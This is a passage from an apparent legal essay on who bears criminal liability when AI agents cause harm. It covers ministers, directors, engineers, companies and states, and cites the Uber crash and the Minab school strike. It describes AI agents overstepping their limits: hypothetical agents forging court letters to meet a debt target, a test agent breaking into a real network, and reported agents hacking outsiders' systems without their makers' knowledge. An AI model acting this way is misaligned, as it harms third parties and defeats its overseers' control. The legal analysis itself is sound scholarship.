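If the manager believed the minister's claim that the false files were for a training exercise, the manager is an innocent agent and the minister is an indirect perpetrator under the old rules. Kızılırmak accepts indirect perpetration with AI only in cases like this, where someone makes another person use the system to commit a crime.

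A manager who knew the truth committed the crime directly, using the AI agent as a tool, so there is again a free and guilty person between the minister and the harm. To call the minister a perpetrator, a court would have to apply Roxin's theory to the people in the organization or find that the minister and the manager committed the crime jointly. In Coco's example of joint perpetration, a data analyst hides a weapon's errors, an engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorizes the strike.

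Automation makes Roxin's theory harder to apply to the people who remain. A ministry that replaces three thousand clerks with agents may keep only four or five people who can configure them, and if they refuse, there may be nobody else who can do the work. Under Roxin's exception for the lone specialist, a minister who would have been a perpetrator when acting through the clerks could be only an instigator when acting through one of these engineers.

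In Germany this would change the label but not the range of punishment. At the International Criminal Court, prosecutors could charge the minister with ordering the crime. Ordering requires a crime that "in fact occurs or is attempted", and the manager has committed one. Coco mentions that Ambos would class ordering as a form of indirect perpetration anyway.

The chain can also end with people. In Case A, the police officers who believe the false files are the minister's innocent agents. Teichmann analyses frauds on company employees in the same way. If a criminal tricks an employee into running a script that deletes data, the employee is a human intermediary, and the computer is only the medium through which the criminal deceived him.

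Sometimes a human operator approves what the AI proposes. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) describe a missile strike on a supposed weapons cache that turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. They ask whether the programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are responsible. Calling the AI a tool does not settle this, because all of them helped to put it to use, and a court would have to consider each person's responsibility separately. A superior who knew that the system had mistaken the shelter for a target and let an unsuspecting operator approve the strike could be an indirect perpetrator, acting through the operator.

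### A leader who only sets a goal

Direct perpetration is hardest to establish when the leader has done nothing that resembles the offence. According to Koch (2008), the German phrase for committing a crime oneself means committing it with one's own hand. The director in Case B set a collection target, and the agents later wrote the false letters without anyone asking for them.

German lawyers do not take the idea of committing a crime by one's own hand literally. Teichmann treats the author of malicious code as a direct perpetrator even when the code runs on a timetable after the author has lost all influence over it. He distinguishes control over setting up a process from the power to stop or adjust it later. The director did less than a virus writer to set up the harm but has far more power to end it, since one message would stop the letters.

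The virus writer, however, chose the harm. For Teichmann, the perpetrator's act is starting the process according to a plan for the crime, and the perpetrator must at least have accepted the result. An instruction to meet a target is the same act whether the leader expects honest letters or forged ones. It has no harmful feature comparable to the poison in Saunders's apple, which was there whatever anyone believed. The verdict then depends almost entirely on the leader's state of mind, although criminal law normally uses conduct as a separate check.

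Objective attribution restores part of that check. A leader who tells agents to collect debts by whatever works, and has nobody read their letters, creates much more legally disapproved risk than one who tells them to use lawful means and allows them to send only approved letters. A court can compare the two arrangements without examining the leader's state of mind. But it would mostly be judging whether the leader took proper precautions, and poor precautions alone do not amount to fraud.

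### What the tool view means for the three cases

In Case A the minister is a direct perpetrator of every detention that took effect without a human decision, and an indirect perpetrator of the arrests by officers who believed the files. The court does not have to decide whether the agents were ready to obey or whether the department had detached itself from the law. Offences that only a public official can commit cause no difficulty either, because the minister holds an office and the agents do not need to. Prosecutors would have to choose between instigation and Roxin's theory only for arrests by officers who knew the files were false.

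Under the tool view, it makes no difference in Case B that the lender is a licensed business. This is the view's clearest advantage over Roxin's theory. The forged letters count as the director's own if the director foresaw that the agents would deceive borrowers and accepted it. Without proof of that, the director cannot be convicted of fraud in any form. If a collections manager had set up the agents and knew about the letters, the manager would be the more likely perpetrator. Coco also accepts that a user with a legal duty to stop a system can be a perpetrator by deliberately letting it run. This could apply to a director who found out about the letters later and did nothing.

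Under Gaeta's way of dividing up a crime, the break-in in Case C is the engineers' act, because they launched the agent against a network. But they did not know that the network was real and belonged to someone else, which is the circumstance that makes the act criminal. Where the law punishes only intentional intrusion, a court would have to acquit them even if it attributed the break-in to them.

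## The view that leaders answer for failing to control AI agents

To convict the director in Case B as a perpetrator, prosecutors would have to prove that the director accepted the fraud. Other lawyers ask whether the leader had a duty to prevent the crime, regardless of who committed it. Generals have gone to prison for ignoring their troops' crimes, and courts convict factory owners who leave dangerous machines running. But states wrote the international rule on superiors with human subordinates in mind, and domestic law punishes carelessness only for some kinds of harm.

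### Article 28, element by element

Superior responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders and civilian superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Civilian superiors need not be politicians. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda, which had a similar rule, convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly for failing to stop employees who took part in the genocide.

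The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish those crimes. The International Criminal Court examined this requirement in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges saw signs of control if troops followed a commander's orders or if he could discipline and replace them. They treated a weak chain of command, or an intermediary between the commander and his men, as a sign that he lacked control.

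The subordinates must also have committed, or been about to commit, a crime under the Statute, such as a war crime or a crime against humanity. Ordinary fraud and hacking are not crimes under the Statute.

The required knowledge depends on the kind of superior. A military commander is liable if he knew of the crimes or "should have known" of them in the circumstances, so a general who never reads his reports risks liability. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who never asked for reports may have had no such information to disregard. The crimes must also concern activities for which the civilian superior was responsible.

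Finally, the superior must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. Three of the five appeals judges acquitted Bemba on this point in 2018, in part because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a commander whose troops were fighting in another country.

The crimes must have occurred "as a result" of the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and the judges in Bemba's case disagreed about what this meant. Some would have required a high probability that proper supervision would have prevented the crimes. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, who voted to acquit, thought no causal link was necessary. A commander who fails to punish a crime can hardly have caused it, since it has already happened.

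### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that Article 28 does not cover the relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon, because controlling a tool differs from having authority over people. Armies train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and threaten them with punishment when training is not enough. Neither method works on a weapon. A commander can withdraw or replace an autonomous weapon, but he can do the same with a rifle, so that power does not make the weapon his subordinate.

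Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) take the opposite view of software that picks its own targets in an enemy's computer networks in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They think its relationship with a commander "resembles and replicates" a soldier's, because both act within an organized system of command that limits their independence. The commander can give the software orders, confine it to certain networks, watch what it does and shut it down. They also use the idea of replaceability from the Katanga decision as evidence of control.

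Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may lack control of a weapon. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, worked inside a network with no connection to the internet, where its operators could not reach it. In such a case a court would have to ask whether anyone still had effective control. If a weapon goes "rogue" and pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's framework, Buchan and Tsagourias would not hold the commander liable. But a weapon has not disobeyed if it carries out an order in an unexpected way because it processes information differently.

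That last distinction is hard to draw for AI agents. The lender's agents forged court orders that nobody had asked for, but they did so to meet the director's target, so on this approach they probably remained within the framework of command. An agent that started moving the lender's money to its own account would be outside it. Many cases will fall in between, and the more freedom the leader gives the agents, the more of their conduct will look like obedience.

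Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders cannot plead that they did not understand the technology, and must check what the software reports instead of assuming it is true. Commanders must also install updates that help the software tell civilian networks from military ones. If it is about to attack civilians, they must recode it or turn it off, and if they cannot reach it, they may even have to warn the enemy. A commander who made a reasonable assessment that turned out wrong is not liable. A court also cannot infer that he knew what was coming if the software gave him too much data to process or struck within nanoseconds. But Buchan and Tsagourias add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that he could not control or had not tested.

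Spadaro also argues that a commander lacks effective control over a machine because he can never punish it or hand it over to a prosecutor. This is weaker than her argument from the article's wording, which refers to "forces" and "subordinates". The Court defines effective control as the ability to prevent, repress or report crimes. Any one of these is enough, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can prevent many crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that the Bemba judges read "repress" to mean "restrain" or "hold back", which could include repairing the software.

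### No crime for the superior to answer for

Even if a court accepted that software can be a subordinate, it would still have to find that the software committed a crime, which normally requires a guilty mind.

Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether the software might have a guilty mind. It can register that a target is civilian and that an attack will destroy it, which looks a little like knowledge. They prefer to treat the harmful act as enough, whether or not the software is guilty. A commander has to step in before a crime is complete, and need not know which of his soldiers is committing it. In their view, he is also liable if the soldier who kills civilians is too mentally ill to be guilty.

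Spadaro sees the mentally ill soldier as an exception in a system that normally deals with people who can be guilty, whereas a machine never can be. She insists that someone must have committed the crime in all its elements before a superior can answer for it, which also creates a problem when a human operates the weapon. If the weapon's autonomy kept its operator from knowing what it would do, the operator has committed no crime, so the superior has none to answer for. The first malfunction that kills civilians may therefore leave nobody liable, but it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If the operator then keeps using the faulty weapon with the required knowledge, the superior is liable for letting it happen.

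The disagreement is about what superior responsibility punishes. Buchan and Tsagourias think it punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty, so in their view a commander can be liable even if no subordinate is guilty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supported that reading in one of its trials. But Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that Article 28 makes commanders responsible *for* the crimes of their subordinates, which favours Spadaro's view.

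Legislators could make neglect a separate offence, and Germany has partly done so. Its Code of Crimes against International Law punishes a commander who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime as severely as the subordinate. A commander who supervises carelessly faces at most three years in prison. Both rules apply only if a subordinate commits an offence. Spadaro doubts that dropping this requirement would be useful, and fears that it would make anyone nominally in control of a weapon liable without real guilt. This is a serious objection to convicting such a person of a war crime, but a weaker one to creating a lesser offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous system, whose name and penalty would match what the person did wrong.

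### Owners, employers and omissions

Domestic criminal law often does not require a subordinate to have committed a crime for a leader to be liable. In German law, a guarantor is someone with a legal duty to act, such as a parent who must feed a child. Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, a guarantor who does not prevent a harmful result can be as liable as someone who caused it, though the court may reduce the sentence.

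A business owner can be a guarantor because the business creates dangers. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a company whose leather spray had left users with breathing difficulties, some of them life-threatening. The managers discussed the complaints in May 1981 and decided against a recall. The court held them responsible for negligent injury before that meeting and intentional injury after it. Scientists never identified the harmful ingredient, but the court ruled out the other explanations and concluded that the spray had caused the illnesses. Prosecutors could argue in the same way that an AI agent caused harm, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

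Employers also have a duty to prevent crimes by their staff, but only crimes connected with the business. In 2011 the same court acquitted a foreman at a municipal works depot who had not stopped his men from attacking a colleague, because the attacks had nothing to do with the depot's work. In 2009 it upheld the conviction of the head of internal audit at Berlin's street-cleaning company. He knew that the company was overcharging property owners and kept quiet, which made him guilty of aiding the fraud.

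The duty concerning dangerous things suits AI agents better, because it exists whether or not anyone commits a crime. A company that runs agents can have a duty to keep them from harming people without being their employer. Classifying agents as tools therefore helps the prosecution here, whereas it would block a conviction under Article 28.

Negligence law also avoids the dispute over who counts as a perpetrator. German courts treat everyone whose carelessness contributed to a death as a perpetrator of negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant took less care than a sensible person in that position would have, that the death was foreseeable, and that proper care would have prevented it. An agent's unpredictability does not necessarily make a death unforeseeable, because a manager may know that an agent will make mistakes with a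 hospital's drug orders without knowing which ones.

American law can be much harsher on executives in a few regulated fields. John Park was president of a national supermarket chain when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the problem to others. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended it. He was fined $250. Few people would accept liability on so little evidence of fault if the penalty were prison.

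### The Uber test car

On a March night in 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and investigators said a television show was streaming on the phone of its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept recalculating where she was going. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures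 and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

The county attorney who cleared Uber in March 2019 did not explain why. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. No manager or engineer at Uber faced charges.

A case against a manager would have been harder to prove than the one against Vasquez. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and different people had made the decisions about braking, staffing and pedestrians. Each could say that the safety driver was there to catch what the software missed. That is a poor excuse if they knew how quickly people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and the board thought Uber had not done enough about this problem. But a prosecutor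 would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular manager's conduct was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Most AI agents have no equivalent of a safety driver. If an agent that handles emergency calls sends an ambulance to the wrong town and the patient dies, prosecutors would have to examine the managers who decided that nobody would monitor it. Those managers could not blame a monitor, but they would be less directly connected to the death than Vasquez was.

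### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The American commander in the region conceded in May that the military's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

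The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as a military target because the building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security. Between 2013 and 2016, the school acquired its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. A preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to this outdated intelligence.

The part that AI played is much less certain. American forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. In March the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had worked with old data. But according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets, and that some staff had trusted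 its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. No one has reported that the software ordered or carried out the attack. On 26 November *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported former officials' view that the systems had mostly done what their makers programmed them to do, and that people may be unable to keep up. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by then.

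People had opportunities to notice the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". American doctrine leaves the decision to strike with commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that the doctrine also makes checking the underlying intelligence optional, though a former senior intelligence official called skipping that step unthinkable.

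Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. EconoTimes reports the crime as deliberately targeting a civilian object, which is a different offence. Either way, the finding is about a state, and its standard of proof is far below what a criminal court would need to convict an officer.

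Superior responsibility may not help prosecutors much. If the officer who approved the strike honestly believed that the building was a military base, he probably did not commit the war crime of attacking civilians, and his general would then have no subordinate's crime to answer for. The "should have known" test does not change this, because it lowers the standard for what the general had to know about a subordinate's crime but still requires that crime. Even Buchan and Tsagourias's theory does not fit, since Maven recommended a target and people fired the missiles.

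The ignored warnings are more promising for a prosecutor. Spadaro notes that some definitions of war crimes also cover recklessness. An official who knew that the data might be years out of date and went ahead anyway might meet such a definition, and a superior who knew of this and did nothing could also be liable. Superiors also have a duty to investigate. Egypt Independent reported that the military had not begun a standard review of the strike by early July, although a separate investigation had been under way since March. Delay by itself proves little, but a superior who buries evidence of a crime breaches the duty to refer it to the authorities.

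Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so any trial would most likely be in an American court. The closest precedent is discouraging for the victims' families. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The military disciplined sixteen people but prosecuted none because it concluded that the attack was unintentional.

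### A prime minister, a director and a team of engineers

In Case A, this view is more useful against people around the minister than against the minister. Suppose the prime minister receives a report that the files are invented and ignores it. Because the minister is a human subordinate who has committed a crime, Article 28 could apply to the prime minister without any decision about the status of AI agents, provided that the detentions amount to a crime against humanity. A prime minister who merely failed to ask questions is not liable under the civilian test. A new minister who learns that the files are invented and keeps the prisoners in their cells is liable under the ordinary law on unlawful detention, because each further day of detention continues the crime.

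This view is aimed at leaders like the director in Case B, but it may not lead to a conviction. A director who learned of the forged letters and did nothing could be guilty of fraud by omission, but one who only avoided asking would be merely careless, which is not enough for fraud. Under a weaker German rule, an owner who neglects the supervision needed to prevent offences in the business can face a regulatory fine of up to a million euros. But that rule also requires that an offence has occurred, and lawyers would have to settle whether a letter written by an AI agent counts as one.

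The engineers in Case C would escape conviction even if a court found them negligent, because they did not intend the break-in. But if the same agent had broken into a hospital's network and switched off the equipment keeping a patient alive, prosecutors could consider negligent homicide for the same conduct. If the company received the first complaint and then ran the test again without checking the connection, the engineers could no longer plausibly claim they had believed the simulation was closed.

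## The view that the company, or the AI system, should be the defendant

The director in Case B and the engineers in Case C were careless, but fraud and hacking require intent, so a court would probably acquit them. Some lawyers would charge the lender or the software company instead. American courts have accepted for more than a century that a company can commit a crime, although it has no mind and cannot go to prison. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for giving illegal rebates on sugar shipments. But courts usually convict a company by attributing a human being's crime to it, and perhaps no human being committed one in these two cases.

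### An employee's crime

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The employee can be very junior. If a clerk at the lender had forged court orders to meet the collection target, the lender would be guilty of fraud even if the director had forbidden it.

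An AI agent is not an employee and has no guilty mind, as Slabe points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Prosecutors would therefore have to find someone at the lender who knew enough. One wilfully blind employee might suffice, since American courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) applies this doctrine to the federal hacking statute, but reported at the end of July 2026 that there were no criminal cases under that statute about autonomous hacking by AI agents.

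Prosecutors could also add together what several employees knew, as an appeals court allowed in 1987 after the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals. One of the lender's employees might know that the agents' letters look official, and another might know that no court has ordered anything. But courts have been much less willing to find an intent to defraud this way when no individual employee had one.

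The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule so that an AI system's conduct counts as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it. His definition of control, quoted in Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability*, covers the power to design a system, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. A court would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, such as the lender's forged letters but not the software company's single break-in. The benefit requirement narrows the rule less than it seems to, because a developer that charges for every letter its model writes also benefits. Slabe objects that a company's precautions would make no difference to its guilt.

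An August 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, goes against this reform. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), the judges called an AI agent a "tool, not a person" under the hacking statute. If courts read the statute the same way in criminal cases, an agent cannot commit the hacking offence that its company would have to answer for.

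### A senior manager's crime

English judges used to convict a company of a crime requiring a guilty mind only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", which in practice meant a board member. In 1971 the supermarket chain Tesco avoided conviction over a misleading price because the store manager who had failed to check the shelves was too junior to count as its directing mind.

Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in December 2023 and for all other crimes in 2026. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, with a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the organization, or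 in running it. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists computer misuse among the offences covered.

The rule is harsher than the American one because the manager need not have intended to benefit the company. In theory, a company could be guilty of a fraud that its own finance chief committed against it. As in the United States, good safeguards are no defence. It is unclear how prosecutors will use the rule, because by late May 2026 they had not brought any cases under the 2023 version.

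A coordinating agent that runs a lender's whole collections business does much of what a senior manager does, but the definition of a senior manager covers only individuals, and the individual must have committed an offence. The rule therefore does not apply if every manager was merely careless. If the head of collections discovered the forged letters and dishonestly kept them going, however, the lender could be guilty of fraud, even if the board had ordered regular checks and he had hidden the results.

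### A badly run organization

Under some laws, a company's liability depends on how it organizes itself. Austria combines this with the approach based on managers. An Austrian company is liable if a manager commits an offence on its behalf, or if an ordinary employee commits one that management could have prevented or made much harder by taking due care. Even the second rule applies only if an employee has broken the criminal law.

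The Swiss criminal code looks more promising because it punishes a company that did not take all reasonable measures to prevent listed offences such as bribery and money laundering, whether or not any individual is punishable. In 2016, however, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of PostFinance, the postal service's bank, which had paid out 4.6 million francs in cash to a customer. The court held that the bank could not be liable because prosecutors had not proved that anyone committed money laundering. A bank whose AI agents moved criminal money without any employee's knowledge could make the same argument.

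Britain's offence of corporate manslaughter avoids the problem, but only when someone dies. A company is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. No individual has to be guilty. If a hospital's managers left an AI agent to order drugs with nobody checking, and a patient died, prosecutors could bring the case without deciding the agent's legal status.

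Australian judges have inferred a company's intent from how it operated. Krook relies on a 2024 decision about a college that had dropped two checks on people enrolling in online courses. Many then ran up government loans for courses they never took. The judges treated the enrolment system as evidence of what the college intended. This was a civil case under consumer law, so it does not show that a criminal court would do the same. But it closely fits Case B, because the director's system, with its target and lack of checks, also made money from people who did not understand what was happening to them.

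Weigend would write a separate statute for harm caused by AI. It would punish a company that controls and benefits from a system if the company was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising it. He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and restrain it. He rejects liability without fault because it would discourage useful automation, and recognizes that society might prefer to accept some risks and leave compensation to insurance.

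His new liability would cover harm that nobody can trace to a particular person, including harm from a system's unforeseeable learning. But a company is not normally negligent for failing to prevent something unforeseeable. The negligence would have to be the use of a system whose behaviour nobody could predict, and by that standard many companies that run AI agents are already negligent.

### Failing to prevent a crime

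Since 1 September 2025, a large organization in the United Kingdom has committed an offence if an associated person commits fraud to benefit it or its clients and it did not have reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the organization, including employees, subsidiaries and some contractors. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, an organization is large if it meets two of three conditions: a turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, or more than 250 employees. Prosecutors need not show that any senior person knew of the fraud, as WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) stresses.

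This offence requires an associated person to have committed a fraud, so it may not apply when a director never asked how the agents met their target, even though it seems suited to that case. The agents perform services for the lender in the ordinary sense of the words, but they are not persons and cannot be dishonest in law. The firm that supplies them might be an associated person, since "person" in English statutes normally includes companies, but it would have to commit the fraud itself.

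The result is perverse, because a lender with three hundred debt collectors needs reasonable procedures to stop them forging letters. If it replaces them with AI agents, nobody is left in collections whose fraud would make it liable. Weigend foresaw this in general terms when he warned that companies might replace staff with robots to escape prosecution.

Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, proposes a new offence to close the gap. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it holds most of the evidence about its safeguards. He points out that the United States already punishes some compliance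 failures as offences in themselves, and that TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about inadequate controls on money laundering.

The great advantage of the offence is that a court would not need to determine what the AI system knew, but its wording would need work. The lender in Case B deployed its agents but probably did not develop them, so the case against it would fail, while the developer that sold them would have to defend its safeguards. The offence also depends on harm alone. An agent that bankrupts a competitor by finding cheaper suppliers has caused harm, so a legislature would have to specify which harms count.

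### Why states are not defendants

Companies can be defendants in many countries, but states almost never can. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons. The judges at Nuremberg had given the classic reason for trying individuals: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities." At the Rome conference in 1998, France proposed extending the court's jurisdiction to companies but not states, and the delegates could not agree even on that.

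A state can still be responsible in the way that a party is responsible for breaking a treaty. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not convict Serbia of a crime.

National law also mostly shields the state from criminal liability. The French criminal code makes legal persons liable "with the exception of the State". Britain can prosecute a government department for corporate manslaughter, but not for decisions on public policy. Even where prosecution is possible, state prosecutors would be charging their own employer, and taxpayers would pay the fine.

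The gap is widest when a government uses AI against its own people. Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. He knows that others could misuse it, and the government later uses the flags to round up members of a flagged group. An international prosecutor can investigate what the officer and the ministers did, but cannot charge the government.

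### Krook's proposals for users and developers

Krook asks, for five situations in which an AI agent organizes a crime, whether the user, the agent, the developer and the people hired for errands would each be liable. Of the twenty answers, he counts one clear yes, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party escapes liability. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which he does not want to punish.

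For users, he proposes liability without proof of fault where the danger is common knowledge. He takes the idea from England's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the harm it does. A user who released an agent known to be dangerous, such as one without safeguards, would be its keeper. The Animals Act is about compensation, so the law on dangerous dogs is a closer model for criminal liability. An owner can be convicted if his dog is dangerously out of control, even if he did not expect it to misbehave.

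Krook would extend the same liability to the people whom agents hire, which seems harsh for someone paid to buy a backpack. He also considers a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, but concedes that it could cover researchers who bypass safeguards to test them. He doubts that requiring a human to approve each decision would work, because a group of agents may make hundreds of decisions in succession and nobody can tell beforehand which email will be the critical one.

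He would treat a developer's poor safety culture as recklessness, by analogy with the Australian college. He would also hold developers liable without fault for harm to society as a whole, such as an attack with biological weapons, as English law does with chemical plants that poison rivers. He admits that developers have tried for many years, without success, to stop users from getting round safeguards. A developer could then be guilty of failing to do something that nobody knows how to do, whereas a chemical company can at least store less poison.

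### Charging the executives

Critics whom Weigend cites object that shareholders, creditors and employees pay a company's fine, although the fault lay with the managers who made the decisions. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers that prosecuting a company should not be a substitute for prosecuting guilty individuals. That advice is of little use where an AI agent did the act, since there may be no guilty individual to prosecute.

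Calls to charge executives grew louder in 2026 after AI agents under test at several companies broke into outsiders' systems. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether the heads of AI companies would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created committed a cyberattack. The American precedents include the Park case, which concerned the president of a supermarket chain with rats in its warehouse, and the 1943 Dotterweich case, which concerned the head of a drug company. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man knew of the violation, but an officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

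Executives would plausibly be more careful if they could go to prison. But the word "whenever" would also cover an executive who had taken every sensible precaution, and American judges have largely confined convictions without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. The threat could also make companies less willing to look for problems. Anthropic found three intrusions by reviewing its own test records, and its executives would have had less reason to order that review if each discovery had exposed them to prosecution.

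Requiring negligence would answer most of this. The Australian laws that Slabe helped to introduce provide for up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death at work. Slabe himself would charge only the company. He argues that a conviction damages the careers of the people who run it, and that a judge could have a model withdrawn or place the company on supervised probation. These consequences go beyond a fine, but they would have little effect on an executive who has already left.

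Some lawyers would also treat executives as perpetrators who act through their staff, which raises the question of whether Roxin's theory can apply to a lawful business.

### Punishing the AI system

A few scholars would prosecute the AI system itself. Hallevy, who also proposed treating AI as an innocent agent, argued in the same 2010 article that a sufficiently capable system could be directly liable. He likened deleting the software to the death penalty and switching it off for a period to imprisonment. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch argued in 2019 that the law could treat some systems as showing insufficient regard for other people's interests. They thought a coherent case for punishing AI was possible, but rejected the idea because its drawbacks were too great and it would change the law too radically.

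Much of this argument rests on comparing AI systems with companies, a comparison Weigend disputes. A company makes free decisions through its managers, who can also be deterred, pay victims and reform the business. Present AI systems can do none of this, although engineers can retrain them. He also thinks that retribution makes sense only for someone who can feel punished and connect the punishment with the wrong. Krook adds that if a court punishes one copy of a model, the user can start another, and if it punishes the whole model, it punishes every copy for what one did.

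The Max Planck Institute's *Three Criminal Responsibility Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence Agency* describes a project that avoids the question of blame and asks whether AI agents can respond to threats of punishment or learn, as children do, to cause less harm. Some might, but a developer can retrain a dangerous model without a trial, and a court can order a company to stop using one without finding the model guilty.

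### Criminal investigations so far

Florida has come close to a criminal case against an AI company. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, began an inquiry into OpenAI, widened it to cover possible criminal charges, and filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). In late September he asked a state court for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT, citing OpenAI systems that had hacked other companies' servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). That allegation helps the civil case because it suggests that the company cannot control its product, but it would hurt a prosecution for hacking, where the state would have to prove that someone knew.

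Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of the social media company X in 2025 and later extended it to Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot. Police searched X's French offices in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned its owner, Elon Musk, for questioning. The suspected offences include complicity in spreading sexual images of children. Those allegations concern a service that people used to make or share illegal material, so there are human offenders whom the company might have helped. The case is therefore not a test of criminal responsibility when an AI agent acts on its own.

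Other American authorities have used civil powers. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws in August, after fifteen states had demanded records and tighter controls. OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Hugging Face did not sue and worked with OpenAI on the repairs. Slabe thinks this was sensible for a small company that depends on larger ones, and it is also a reason not to leave enforcement to the victims.

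### The ministry, the lender and the software company

In Case A, no international prosecutor can charge the ministry or the state, and few national prosecutors could. The minister remains the main defendant. A company that supplies the agents is easier to prosecute than it would be if no human had committed a crime. If one of its senior managers knew what the files were for and deliberately kept the service running, he could be an accessory to the minister's crime. A rule like the British one could then make the company guilty too.

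In Case B, the lender is guilty of fraud in the United States if any employee knowingly took part in the deception to help it meet the target, and in the United Kingdom if a senior manager did. If everyone was only careless, the lender is not guilty of fraud in either country, or of the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. It would be liable under Weigend's statute, because it ran the agents, profited from the letters and assigned nobody to read them. This situation is the strongest case for reform, since the victims lost money through a system that the lender designed, and a fine could take the profit away.

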